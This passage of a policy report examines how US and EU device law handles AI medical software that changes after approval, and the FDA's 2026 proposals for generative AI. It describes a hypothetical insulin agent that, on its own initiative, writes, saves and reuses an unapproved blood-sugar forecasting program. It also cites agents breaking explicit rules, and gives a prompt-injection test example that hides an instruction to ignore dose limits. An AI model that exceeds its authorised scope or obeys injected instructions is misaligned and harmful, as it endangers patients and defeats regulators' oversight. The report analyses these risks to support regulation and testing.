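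In a second scenario, the maker finds that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The maker wants to add this ability to the label, but must make a new submission because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. The example is close to self-expansion, because nobody set out to build the new ability. It doesn't settle what would happen if the maker said nothing and left the label unchanged. In that case the alarm might still sound only when the patient became unstable, and no one at the bedside would see a prediction, whereas an agent could show its prediction to a patient straight away.

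The FDA applies the plan's terms strictly. In another example, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for a patient group named in the plan, but has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the protocol's. That change also needs a new submission. Departing from a plan can make a device adulterated and misbranded, legal terms for some serious violations, and the FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the August 2025 guidance also covers modifications that still require a new submission.

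The maker must be able to describe the changes in a plan in advance, because the right test depends on what a change does. For a tool that predicts low blood sugar, the maker would count missed lows and false alarms. For a tool that estimates carbohydrates from photographs of meals, it would compare the estimates with weighed food. A reviewer who reads only that "the agent may build useful tools" cannot tell which test to demand or what result would be good enough.

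### How EU law treats changes

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no single equivalent of the two American triggers. A maker whose device needed a notified body must tell that body if it plans substantial changes to its quality system or to the range of devices the system covers. If the notified body has approved an individual device's design, as it does for most Class III devices, the maker also needs the body's approval for changes that could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use.

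The term "significant change" applies more narrowly, to devices certified under the older EU directives. Such a device can no longer stay on sale during the transition to the regulation if its design or intended purpose changes significantly. The MDCG's guidance treats a new diagnostic or therapeutic feature in software as a significant change, but not an ordinary bug fix.

The regulation also places the manufacturer's obligations on anyone else, such as a hospital, who changes a device's intended purpose or modifies it in a way that may affect its compliance. Adapting a device for an individual patient without changing its purpose is exempt. A hospital may also make devices for its own patients under lighter rules if, among other conditions, it can justify why no equivalent product on the market meets their needs.

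Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" is a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose that the provider had assessed. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. But if a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications. Like a PCCP, this exception works only if the provider knows beforehand what the changes will be.

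A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system in its work, such as a hospital. It becomes the provider, with the provider's duties, in any of three situations:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

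For example, a hospital that set up a general chatbot to triage emergency patients could become the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's original provider would normally have to cooperate by giving the hospital information, but it can limit this duty by clearly ruling out such changes in advance.

### An insulin agent that predicts low blood sugar

Suppose the FDA has cleared an agent that relays a doctor's insulin plan to adults with type 2 diabetes. It records their readings and has fixed software calculate each dose, as UpDoc does, except that it can also write and run programs, because its maker wanted it to draw charts. Its PCCP covers new types of insulin and new ways to enter data.

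One evening, a woman who has eaten very little asks the agent whether her blood sugar might drop overnight. The agent writes a program that estimates the risk from three weeks of her readings. It runs the program and tells her that the risk is low. It then saves the program and, over the following month, uses it for other patients. The likely answers under US law are:

| Step | Has the device changed? | Has its purpose changed? | Who changed it? | Who must file with the FDA? |
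|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the program | Probably not | No | Nobody yet | Nobody |
| Uses it once | Debatable | Probably not | The agent | The company, if it must report a malfunction |
| Saves it | Yes, for this patient | Not by that alone | The agent, using storage the company provided | The company, if it keeps the tool |
| Uses it for others | Yes | Probably, if the company knows and allows it | The agent, or a hospital that shares the program | The company, or possibly the hospital |

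Writing the program doesn't change the software that the company shipped, which already included the ability to write code. A program that nobody has run can't yet mislead a patient. Treating every draft as a new device would make little sense, since the agent may write and discard several before it produces a chart.

The first use is harder to classify. The company could say the device is unchanged and has malfunctioned, as if it had displayed the wrong reading. It would then have to investigate once it learned of the problem, and report it to the FDA if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. A wrong forecast could easily be that dangerous, because a patient relying on it might skip a snack, and severe low blood sugar in her sleep could cause a seizure.

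Yet the program may have worked as the agent designed it, and the forecast may have been correct. If the company's engineers had added the same program, the change would clearly have required a new 510(k) under the third question in the software guidance. It seems odd for the answer to depend on whether an engineer or the agent wrote the code. The better argument for treating the first use as a malfunction is that the function lasted only a few seconds, and the product was then the same as before.

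This isn't ordinary off-label use either, because no doctor chose it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2015) exempted some devices from 510(k) if they were intended for a patient named in a doctor's order, but no doctor gave such an order here.

Saving the program greatly strengthens the case that the device has changed, because the product now has a lasting function that the cleared version lacked. The change affects only one patient, but under the FDA's guidance on PCCPs, a modification can apply to a single patient. This modification is not in the plan, so the ordinary rules on change apply.

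A saved program doesn't necessarily need a 510(k). If the agent saved a template for drawing charts, the company could probably just document it. But the company can't document a program it doesn't know about, and it can't ask for clearance before a change that takes the agent less than a second. So the only practical time to file is before the company sells an agent that can save new programs.

If the company finds the forecasting program and deletes it to return the product to its cleared specification, it probably doesn't need a new 510(k). If it must also add a safeguard to prevent serious harm, the safeguard may require one. If the company keeps the program because patients like it, the FDA can treat that as the company's own decision. Companies are protected when they merely know that health care providers use a product off-label, but that protection would not clearly help here, because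 the users are patients and the agent chose the function.

Using the program for other patients increases the possible harm. The agent built it from one woman's readings, and it may fail for someone who takes a different insulin or has kidney disease. The company would also find it harder to argue that the intended use hasn't changed, because forecasting a dangerous event is a different task from relaying a doctor's plan. The clotting test example suggests that the FDA would take a prediction for many people seriously. The company might find another predicate, since some glucose monitors already warn of approaching low blood sugar. Otherwise, it would probably need De Novo classification.

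Only those who must register with the FDA have to file a 510(k). The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) exempts hospital staff from registering if their main role is to provide a service with an existing device, so a nurse whose patients received the forecasts would not have to file. A hospital that deliberately copied the program to all its patients' accounts would have a weaker case for exemption, because it might count as a remanufacturer. The FDA defines a remanufacturer as any "person" who significantly changes a finished device's performance, safety specifications or intended use. The agent itself would not meet this definition because it is not a person.

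EU law would assign responsibility somewhat differently. The AI Act's definition of a substantial modification doesn't mention who made the change. The saved program could therefore count as one even if nobody decided to add it, provided it affected compliance with requirements such as accuracy or human oversight. In that case, the company would need a new assessment to keep the program in use. The hospital would not become the provider just because the agent changed itself on the hospital's system, but it might if hospital staff deliberately spread the program.

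In the EU, a device's intended purpose depends on the company's statements, so the agent could forecast low blood sugar for a thousand patients while its official purpose remained relaying insulin plans. The changed device could still breach the safety requirements.

### What if the authorised device includes tool-building?

The company could reply that the agent never changed, because the FDA cleared a system that builds tools within fixed limits and each new program is part of its normal operation. Similarly, an insulin pump doesn't become a new device each time it adjusts a dose according to its rules. The FDA also treats an authorised PCCP as one of a device's technological characteristics, so the agency already accepts that a device can include a process for changing itself.

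This reply is right in principle, but it doesn't help the company in the example. The company obtained clearance for an agent that relays insulin plans, and the FDA did not evaluate the agent's ability to write medical programs. The reply would work only if the original submission had described tool-building, stated the purpose of the tools and included evidence that they were safe.

A company could try to cover the agent's new tools in a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). The FDA says it will consider plans in which software makes the changes automatically, and suggests that makers set "boundaries or guardrails" for them. But it recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes, each with its own test. Section 515C would require the agent to be safe and effective before it built any tools. Every tool would also have to stay within the device's intended use, so the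 company would have to include forecasting in the device's stated purpose from the start.

The more tightly a company defines the tools its agent may build, the easier they are to test, but the less reason it has to let the agent build them. If the only permitted tool is a forecast of low blood sugar over the next eight hours, engineers could write one good version and submit it for clearance.

The agent might still help by fitting the forecast to each patient. A single forecast for everyone may work badly for people with unusual routines, and engineers can't write a separate program for each of them. Fitting the forecast in this way would resemble the FDA's ventilator example, in which the plan let the maker retrain the model for particular sites and a particular group of patients. The company would fix the function, inputs and test in advance, and the agent would decide only how to make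 the calculation. Such an authorisation seems feasible under current law.

The evidence would have to cover the process that produces the tools, because reviewers couldn't inspect tools that didn't exist yet. Device law has a precedent for this. The FDA's quality rules have long required a maker to validate any manufacturing process whose results it can't fully check afterwards. The comparison is imperfect, since a factory tries to make the same product every time, while the agent would deliberately make different ones. A convincing submission would probably include:

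- **A test of many tools.** The company would have the agent build forecasts for a large and varied group of patients, then compare each forecast with later readings that the agent had not seen. It would report missed lows and false alarms separately for groups such as older people and those with kidney disease.
- **A check that the agent can't change.** Separate software would test each new tool on fresh data and reject any that fell below a fixed standard. The MedRSI experiment used a similar method.
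- **Attempts to break the limits.** Testers would try to make the agent build other kinds of tools, reuse one patient's tool for another, or alter a dose. Written rules would not be enough, as ScopeBench showed.
- **A clinical study.** Accurate forecasts don't necessarily help patients, who may eat too much after a false alarm or stop checking their readings after a reassuring forecast.
- **Records and a way back.** The company would log every tool, monitor its results and be able to withdraw it quickly. The FDA's guidance already asks makers about monitoring and about returning devices to an earlier version.

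The first of these would take a lot of testing. If the agent built 300 tools and none failed dangerously, the true rate of dangerous failures could still be as high as about 1%, because the upper 95% confidence limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests. Showing that the rate was below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 tools without a dangerous failure. Both figures assume that the tested tools are a fair sample of those the agent will build later. That is reasonable if all the tools make the same kind of forecast from the same kinds of data, but not if the agent can decide what its next tool is for.

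Section 515C also limits how far one authorisation can support the next. A later 510(k) applicant may use as a predicate only the version that the FDA originally cleared, without the changes made under its plan. The FDA says the changed version can become a predicate only after the agency clears it in a later submission. A competitor therefore couldn't claim equivalence by pointing to tools that an agent had built for itself until the FDA had cleared the version that included them.

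## What would the FDA's 2026 proposals for generative AI change?

Under the FDA's 2026 proposals, intended use would still determine whether a product is a medical device, but the evidence a company needs would depend much more on how the product behaves. Reviewers would check whether it stays within its scope when users try to take it further, and monitoring would continue after it went on sale. The agency set out these ideas in a 30-page discussion paper on 18 August 2026, with 26 questions for public comment under docket FDA-2026-N-7874.

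The word "proposals" overstates the status of the ideas in the FDA's paper. The FDA states on the paper's web page that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and that it isn't meant to change policy or tell companies what evidence to submit. The agency also doesn't claim the legal power to do what the paper describes.

Many companies had expected draft guidance, and they may now wait months or years for a formal policy, according to Covington. The FDA took a similar route with AI devices in general, publishing a discussion paper in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance years later. Meanwhile it made policy case by case, authorising the first PCCPs in 2020, before Congress had given it explicit power to do so. Policy on generative AI could emerge the same way, through clearances like UpDoc's.

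### The risk grid

The FDA would place each function of a device on a grid. One axis is how independently the function acts, and the other is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes four steps on the first axis:

1. Information that doesn't direct anyone to act, such as a cardiovascular risk score.
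2. Information that directs an action, such as urging a patient to seek emergency care.
3. Action under a clinician's supervision.
4. Fully autonomous action.

The second axis runs from limited to severe consequences. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency visit, or on how to adjust long-acting insulin, ranks high, even though the software only provides information. Among autonomous functions, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed case of strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

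This closely resembles the IMDRF's table, but the IMDRF relies on the maker's statement. The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make it less directive. For a chatbot, the agency would consider how a realistic conversation develops as well as the first answer. A function may also rank as more dangerous if patients use it, because they can't check the output. A chatbot so cautious that it sends everyone to the emergency department would also cause harm.

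Covington points out that the grid doesn't show whether a function is a device, how much evidence each part of the grid requires, or how the grid relates to Classes I, II and III. The first omission matters most for products already on sale. In 2024, Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors that analyses users' data and gives them personalised wellness recommendations. MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom said the feature didn't require a premarket submission. The grid can't settle whether Dexcom was right, because it ranks functions already considered devices.

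The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include device makers and developers of foundation models, supports the two axes but thinks companies and reviewers would place similar products differently. It wants objective criteria and worked examples from several areas of medicine. This request seems fair, given the trouble participants in the British workshop had with "You have this disease" and "You may have this disease". The Chamber also worries that a small difference in placement could bring a much heavier burden, which would lead companies to design around the boundary instead of reducing the risk. The EU's Rule 11 already creates a similar incentive.

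The Chamber is less convincing when it objects to presuming that functions for patients are riskier. It compares a tool that collects information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change in medication. The first is safer, but mainly because a doctor will see the information before anyone acts on it. The FDA's reason for concern still holds when no doctor sees the information first.

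### An exam for devices

Digital Health Insights quotes the FDA as saying that testing methods designed for "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative devices. In a slide presentation, FDA scientists gave the related reason that the scope of a product's intended use is hard to define when people can type anything and the product can answer anything.

The agency is therefore considering what it calls a competency-based approach. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* quotes the agency as saying the approach is "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed". Doctors qualify without being tested on every case they might meet, and the FDA reasons that a device with open-ended inputs can't be tested on every case either. The FDA would adapt this idea to device law, a more modest step than licensing software the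 way states license doctors.

The first stage is benchmarking, in which the company runs a large number of test cases through its product without involving patients. It would test the finished device as it intends to sell it, not just the model underneath. The FDA lists ten elements:

| Group | What the company would test |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies; staying within scope; admitting uncertainty |
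| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge; gathering information; calculations; communication |
| Generalisability | Consistent answers when the wording changes; performance in different groups of patients |
| Agents | Planning, handling tool errors and stopping for human approval |

A device's intended use and risk would determine which of the ten it needed, so not every device would need them all. The company would set the scope of testing, the scoring rules and the pass marks in advance, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). Judges would have to be independent of both the company and the model's developer, even if they were language models themselves.

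Innolitics reports that the FDA is considering shared benchmarks, which would let reviewers compare devices on the same test. But a model's training data may include a public test. Public tests can also become so easy that they no longer separate good products from mediocre ones, and their questions may not resemble what real patients ask.

The Chamber dislikes the word "competency" because it could suggest that a device has general, human-like ability. It wants the FDA to test specific tasks under defined conditions of use. The FDA's proposal may already be close to this, since the agency would choose its tests by intended use. But the Chamber's concern about the word is reasonable. If a company's chatbot passed a "competency" exam for insulin advice, patients could easily think that the FDA had found it competent in medicine.

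### Testing whether a device stays in scope

The scope element matters most for products that can do more than their stated purpose. Testers would try to push the device outside its scope with adversarial prompts, with emotional manipulation and by gradually changing the subject over a long conversation. They would also try prompt injection, hiding instructions in material the model reads. For an insulin app, a tester might plead for a diagnosis of a rash, or paste in a laboratory report containing an instruction to ignore the model's dose limits.

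A device would also score lower for refusing too much. This is sensible, because a product could otherwise pass by rejecting anything unusual, a problem Lei and colleagues found in GPT-4o mini. Their tests also support including long conversations in the evaluation, since one out-of-scope answer could make a model more likely to give another.

Such a test would partly fix a weakness in classifying products by their stated purpose. A company could still put its chatbot in a low category by selling it only for mild acne, but it would have to show that the chatbot deals only with acne.

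The scope element could conflict with the one on emergencies, though. If a user of the acne chatbot mentions that one side of her face has started to droop, it should tell her to call an ambulance, not reply that it only discusses acne. It probably shouldn't go on to discuss which kind of stroke she might be having. A good benchmark would therefore need to define the scope as a set of permitted responses rather than a list of permitted topics, and include what to do when a user brings up something dangerous.

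It is also unclear what the pass mark should be. Hostile tests are much harder than ordinary use, and nobody knows how often a product that stays in scope in 99% of them would stay in scope in ordinary use. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the FDA's paper also doesn't cover design inputs, the written requirements that a maker must set for a device and later show that it meets. A company that can't list its product's outputs may not know how to write those requirements.

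### What the FDA asks about agents

The agent element covers planning within a "safety envelope", noticing when a tool has failed, and waiting for a person's approval before taking an irreversible action. These tests would catch some of the behaviour researchers have found. An agent that sent a prescription without approval would fail, and so might one that broke an explicit rule to finish its task, as agents often did in ScopeBench.

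Covington notes that the FDA has not suggested separate rules for agents and has only asked whether they need extra evaluation or oversight. They might, because the benchmarks apply to the device as the company has configured it, and an agent that saves new tools changes its own configuration. For example, the insulin agent that wrote a program to forecast low blood sugar could have passed every test in June and written the program in July, so the tests would not have covered its riskiest function.

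Testers could reduce this problem by counting it as a failure when an agent writes an unapproved medical tool. They would give the agent tasks likely to lead it to build one, then inspect its saved files as well as its answers.

### From test cases to patients

Good benchmark results may not predict how a device performs in a clinic, so the FDA would add a second stage called clinical confirmation. The agency lists five approaches, from the least demanding to the most:

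- **Retrospective evaluation** runs the device on information from past patients.
- **Shadow deployment** runs it during real care, but hides its outputs from the people giving that care.
- **Standardised patients** are trained actors who hold conversations with the device.
- **Clinician adjudication** has doctors judge how the device handled real cases.
- **A prospective study** follows patients from the start, sometimes with random assignment to the device or to ordinary care.

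The FDA would not require a prospective study for every device. That makes sense for a low-risk function, but the less demanding methods are weak at testing whether a device stays within its scope. In a retrospective evaluation, the patient's words are already fixed, so the patient can't reply to an odd remark from the device and the conversation can't drift. Shadow deployment has much the same problem. An agent in shadow mode also can't see what its orders would have led to, because nobody carries them out.

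Actors can react, so they are better at showing whether a conversation will go beyond the intended purpose. They can also play a patient who is frightened or confused, or who won't accept a refusal. But they work from scripts, so they may miss requests that no one at the company has thought of.

Many medical conversations have no single correct answer. For these, the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, or with a median clinician in practice. The second standard may be much lower, but it is reasonable if most patients would otherwise have an ordinary appointment. The agency has asked how large such studies should be. The Chamber wants examples of when shadow deployment would provide reliable enough evidence.

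### Models that belong to someone else

Most companies that make generative devices will probably build them on another company's model. The FDA suggests that the model's developer could voluntarily give the agency a confidential file, called a Foundation Model Device Master File. It might describe the model's architecture, the sources of its training data, known failures in health care, and the developer's promises to notify customers of updates. With the developer's permission, device makers could refer to the file in their applications without being allowed to see its contents. They would remain responsible for the finished product.

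The file would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). It might save several device makers from each asking the same developer for the same facts, but the FDA acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to disclose anything. A company that sells a general-purpose model may not think medical customers are worth the effort, especially if the file gives regulators a record of the model's weaknesses.

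A confidential file would also benefit fewer people than a public one. UpDoc's public documents don't name its language model, and the file would not change that. An FDA reviewer might learn that two devices used the same faulty model, but hospitals and researchers would not.

Updates are a harder problem, because the model's developer may change the model without the device maker changing anything. The FDA has asked what contracts and technical controls could help device makers detect and respond to these updates. A maker might insist on a fixed version of the model, although the supplier will probably retire that version eventually. Innolitics told the FDA in 2024 that makers could rerun a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes. That would reveal a sudden drop in accuracy, but would reveal a new ability only if someone had included a test for it.

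After a change, the maker could repeat the original benchmarks and compare the results. The FDA mentions predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) as one way to authorise this approach in advance. Such a plan would be hard to reconcile with the existing rules, which expect the maker to describe each planned change. A supplier may not disclose what it altered, so the maker would know only that the new version passed the old tests.

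### Where purpose still decides

Taken together, the proposals would divide the work between stated purpose and behaviour:

| Question | What the answer would depend on |
|---|---|
| Is the product a device? | Intended use, as now |
| Which tests must it take? | Intended use and position on the grid |
| How directive is it? | What its outputs lead people to do, whatever the disclaimer |
| Does it stay in scope? | The stated purpose sets the limit, and behaviour decides whether it passes |
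| Is it still safe after sale? | Its behaviour in use, compared with the results before sale |

The first row limits the effect of all the others. A general-purpose chatbot that isn't a device wouldn't have to take an exam, even if millions of people asked it the same questions as an authorised one. The FDA restates in the paper that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". Heavier testing might encourage a company not to state a medical purpose, since it would then avoid all ten elements.

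The change would be substantial for authorised devices. A 510(k) reviewer who suspects that people will use a device for something other than its intended purpose can now do little beyond requiring a warning on the label. A scope test would let the reviewer ask for evidence of how the device responds when people try this. The test would also be easier to defend legally than a demand for proof that the device works for those other uses, because the company would only have to show that its product does what the label describes.

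### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after

In what may be the paper's most consequential idea, the FDA is considering "whether it is appropriate to accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks in return for closer monitoring after sale, as Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports. The monitoring might include repeating the benchmarks periodically, having independent clinicians read a sample of real conversations, and watching for gradual changes in the device's inputs or performance.

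Innolitics argues strongly for this exchange. A study before sale tests one version of a model on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company that has no revenue yet. Monitoring covers the version people are using and can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics proposed the exchange at an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024, and it sells help with testing and applications to the companies that would benefit, so it isn't neutral. But its argument about versions is good, particularly for a device whose supplier may change the model without warning.

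Monitoring finds a failure only after it has reached a patient. The exchange is therefore easiest to accept for mistakes that are mild, fairly common and quick to correct, and much harder to accept for a rare mistake that could kill someone, such as telling a patient who is having a stroke to rest. Lenz notes that older FDA guidance on benefits and risks already allows some exchanges of this kind, but that the agency's device centre has been reluctant to use it.

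The exchange also works only if the monitoring happens. In an earlier consultation on monitoring AI devices, patients wanted stronger reporting and medical groups wanted manufacturers to do it, while device companies asked the FDA to rely on its existing rules, according to Healthcare Dive. Industry groups opposed universal requirements after sale. The American Hospital Association warned that monitoring shouldn't be too burdensome and that small and rural hospitals may lack the staff for it, according to 24x7, a magazine about medical equipment. If the FDA accepted less evidence before sale and these objections then weakened the monitoring, patients would be using devices with less evidence behind them and too little monitoring to make up for it.

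Monitoring could also create a legal risk for companies, because the FDA can treat what a company knows about how patients use its product as evidence of intent. A company that read patients' conversations would learn how they used the product beyond its label, so its lawyers might advise against monitoring. The FDA could remove this worry by promising not to treat monitoring records, by themselves, as evidence of a new intended use. It has already made a similar promise about safety warnings sent to doctors.

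### How many conversations would reviewers have to read?

Suppose a company sells an authorised chatbot for questions about insulin, and one conversation in 1,000 goes out of scope, for instance because the chatbot diagnoses a rash. Independent clinicians read a random sample to check. If a fraction p of all conversations is out of scope, the chance that a single random conversation is acceptable is 1 − p, and the chance that n of them are all acceptable is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, reviewers need that figure to be no more than 5%, which gives:

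n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For one in 1,000, the answer is 2,995 conversations, or about 250 hours of reading at five minutes each. For one in 10,000, it is 29,956 conversations and about 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work for one clinician.

Rare failures can still affect many people. If the chatbot has a million conversations a month and one in 10,000 goes out of scope, 100 will do so each month. A company that read a fresh sample of 2,995 conversations every month would find none of them in about three months out of four.

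These figures assume that reviewers recognise every failure they read. They probably won't, because an unrequested diagnosis may be correct and look helpful. If reviewers catch only a share s of the failures, p in the formula becomes p × s. Missing half of them roughly doubles the work:

| Conversations to read | One in 1,000 out of scope | One in 10,000 out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch every failure | 2,995 | 29,956 |
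| Reviewers catch half | 5,990 | 59,914 |

False alarms add to the burden because someone has to review each one again. If reviewers wrongly flag 1% of acceptable conversations, both samples will contain about three real failures, but the sample of 2,995 will produce about 30 false alarms and the sample of 29,956 about 300.

The formula also assumes that reviewers draw from all conversations at random. Suppose 1,000 equally busy clinics use the chatbot and all the failures come from ten of them, where one conversation in ten goes out of scope. The overall rate is still one in 1,000. If the company, for convenience, reads 100 conversations from each of 30 clinics, it has only about a 26% chance of including any of those ten, though its total of 3,000 may look sufficient. It would need to sample about 260 clinics to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

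Self-expansion would tend to produce clustered failures. An agent that saves a faulty tool at one hospital may reuse it there every day while the same product works properly everywhere else. Failures can also cluster in time. If the supplier replaces the model in April, a sample from March would not measure the new model's performance.

Clusters help, however, if the company knows where to find them. It could read more conversations just after an update, or concentrate on the longest ones. It may not need to sample saved tools at all, because software can record every program an agent keeps. Reviewers would need those records anyway, since a transcript may not show which files an agent opened or what code it ran.

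The FDA has asked whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. Suppose one read all million conversations in a month, caught 80 of the 100 failures and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. Clinicians would then read about 10,000 flagged conversations and find 80 failures, compared with about three in a random sample of nearly 30,000. They would still need to sample the unflagged conversations, because a supervisor built on the same model as the chatbot might miss the same mistakes.

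### What the comments disagree about

The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

One disagreement is over the grid's purpose. The Chamber wants the FDA to use it only to guide risk management and evidence. It argues that existing law must still determine a device's class, whether it has a valid predicate and which route it takes to market, and that the grid shouldn't become a new classification system by accident. This is a strong legal point, because the FDA can't replace the 510(k) test of substantial equivalence with an exam just by publishing a grid. But if the grid had no effect on the route to market, a high-risk generative device could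 still use an older, simpler product as its predicate, as UpDoc did.

Another question is who would develop the evaluation methods. The Chamber wants industry and standards bodies to do this with the FDA. They have much of the technical knowledge, and companies will have to run the tests. But companies would also be helping to set the standards their own products must meet, which makes it more important that whoever judges the results is independent. The AMA has called for risk-based oversight, and provider groups want developers held responsible for how their devices perform, as Vaidya reports.

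Before the comment period ended, some legal experts questioned the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties and warned of confusion among regulators, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. The FDA authorises products, while states license the people who practise medicine. Software that only measures a tumour is clearly a product. But an autonomous system that takes a history, makes a diagnosis and prescribes a drug does work that normally requires a state licence, and an FDA competency exam could look like an attempt to grant one.

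Stakeholders disagreed about whether the FDA needs new powers before the paper came out. After the 2024 advisory meeting, the device industry group AdvaMed maintained that the FDA could already regulate generative AI adequately before and after sale, while the American College of Radiology thought the routes to market needed updating (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). Both may be partly right. The FDA can probably ask for scope tests on a device it is already reviewing, but it would have more trouble enforcing an arrangement that lets a company sell a device first and prove its safety later.

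The FDA does not appear to have issued draft guidance since the comments closed. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the paper would inform future guidance, and that the agency had not yet authorised any device with generative AI. The second statement is hard to reconcile with UpDoc's announcement that its cleared app uses large language models. The department may not count a device whose model is not involved in the dosing decision. If so, it is unclear which devices the new approach would cover.

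The agency has taken one practical step on monitoring since then, its December contract with ECRI.

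## What could be regulated besides the stated purpose?

Regulators could instead control who may provide a medical service, which actions an AI system may take, what the underlying model can do, or how hospitals use the system. Most of these still require a description of what the AI is for, but someone other than the maker could write it.

The note-taking assistant provides three cases for comparing these options. In the first, the assistant can diagnose diseases, but nobody asks it to. In the second, a doctor asks for a diagnosis and it answers. In the third, it works as an agent, writes a program for calculating doses and keeps it for later patients.

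### Licensing AI like a clinician

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a licence for autonomous clinical AI in the medical journal *JAMA* in April 2026. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Bergman explained how it would work in a rural clinic that has lost most or all of its doctors:

1. The AI takes all three parts of the US Medical Licensing Examination and any relevant specialty exams. It must score at least as well as the median recent human candidate.
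2. It sees patients under supervision, as doctors do in residency, and clinicians review its cases.
3. It gets a licence for a defined scope in that clinic. For example, it might take histories and recommend next steps, but need a clinician to prescribe.
4. The licence lasts a year or two, with monitoring throughout.

The AI hands a case to a person if it looks serious or falls outside the licence. Bergman argues that an autonomous system could make up for a shortage of tens of thousands of doctors, whereas tools that assist doctors can't.

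*Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools* (Craven, 2026) describes a similar proposal, which Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard made in *JAMA Health Forum*. They would treat generative AI as "a novel form of intelligence" and have it pass exams, practise under supervision and recertify periodically. The FDA could run the scheme, or a new public-private board could certify AI tools and withdraw certification. Patel's employer, Google, develops medical AI and would benefit if the new system proved easier to satisfy than device law.

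A medical exam reveals less about an AI system than about a person. Examiners can assume that a person who knows the right drug will also notice when a patient has misunderstood a question, but a model may pass without that ability. A model's mistakes may also recur in every clinic that uses it, while a bad doctor harms only their own patients.

The supervised period partly addresses this objection, because clinicians would see the AI deal with real patients. Regulators would have to rely mostly on this period, since the exams probably exclude few leading models. But Craven quotes Chevon Rariy, a doctor on the FDA's digital health committee, who calls it unrealistic to ask exhausted clinicians to audit every output. Rariy supports the comparison with clinical training, but also wants continuous validation.

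Another difficulty is that an AI system, unlike a doctor, has no career to lose. Eric Bressman and colleagues, who proposed licensing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2025, would make liability depend on autonomy. According to Medical Dialogues' *From Software to Practitioner*, the supervising clinician and institution would be liable for restricted or high-risk functions. The developer would be liable, including for malpractice, for lower-risk functions that the AI performs with some autonomy. A company that could lose its licence and be held liable in court would have a strong reason to fix its product.

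The American Medical Association (AMA) rejects the idea of an AI physician, and its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* answers the title question with "Not AI". Under AMA policy, AI should assist doctors and not make decisions autonomously. Doctors have an interest in keeping competitors out, but they may still be right about the risks.

Licensing would not remove the need for a stated purpose. A US doctor's licence generally covers all of medicine, but Bergman's AI would have a list of permitted tasks, like a device's indications. However, a licensing body would approve the list and could require a licence for certain acts. State laws commonly define medical practice by acts such as diagnosing and treating. A similar test could cover a chatbot whose maker disclaims any medical purpose, though someone would still have to decide when an answer about a rash becomes a diagnosis.

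Licensing also offers a model for self-expansion. When a surgeon learns a new operation, the medical licence stays the same, but the hospital decides whether the surgeon may perform it. Bressman asked in the same Penn LDI interview what such local credentialing would mean for AI. For the note-taker, it could mean that the hospital tests a new dosing program before switching it on.

### Who would issue the licence?

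Bergman wants Congress to create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, in the federal health department. The office's certification would bind the states, which requires a statute because a president can't override state law by executive order alone.

Some advocates would rather have states issue licences. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from a think tank, would create a new type of health care provider, the "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider". Its supporters argue that developers must now choose between waiting years for device approval and selling unregulated consumer apps, and that health systems have no way to pay an AI provider. ALEC's *Clinical AI Services Act*, from a group that drafts bills for state legislators, describes autonomous clinical AI as a professional service rather than a federally regulated device.

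A state can license a service, but it can't exempt a product from federal device law by calling it a provider. Utah has already started a pilot in which AI prescribes some drugs. Penn LDI calls the legal position unsettled "at minimum", partly because a bill to let AI prescribe with state approval was still in a congressional committee. Bergman would have states regulate supervision and scope of practice and leave tests of competence to the federal government. If states tested competence, a company might need to satisfy 50 different examiners, or could look for the most lenient one.

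### New routes through device law

Oscar Freyer and colleagues at Dresden University of Technology would keep agents under device regulators but change how the agents reach the market. They argued in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that current rules assume a narrow product that does not evolve after sale and keeps a human in charge. TU Dresden's *Autonomous AI agents in healthcare* (2025) describes their proposals:

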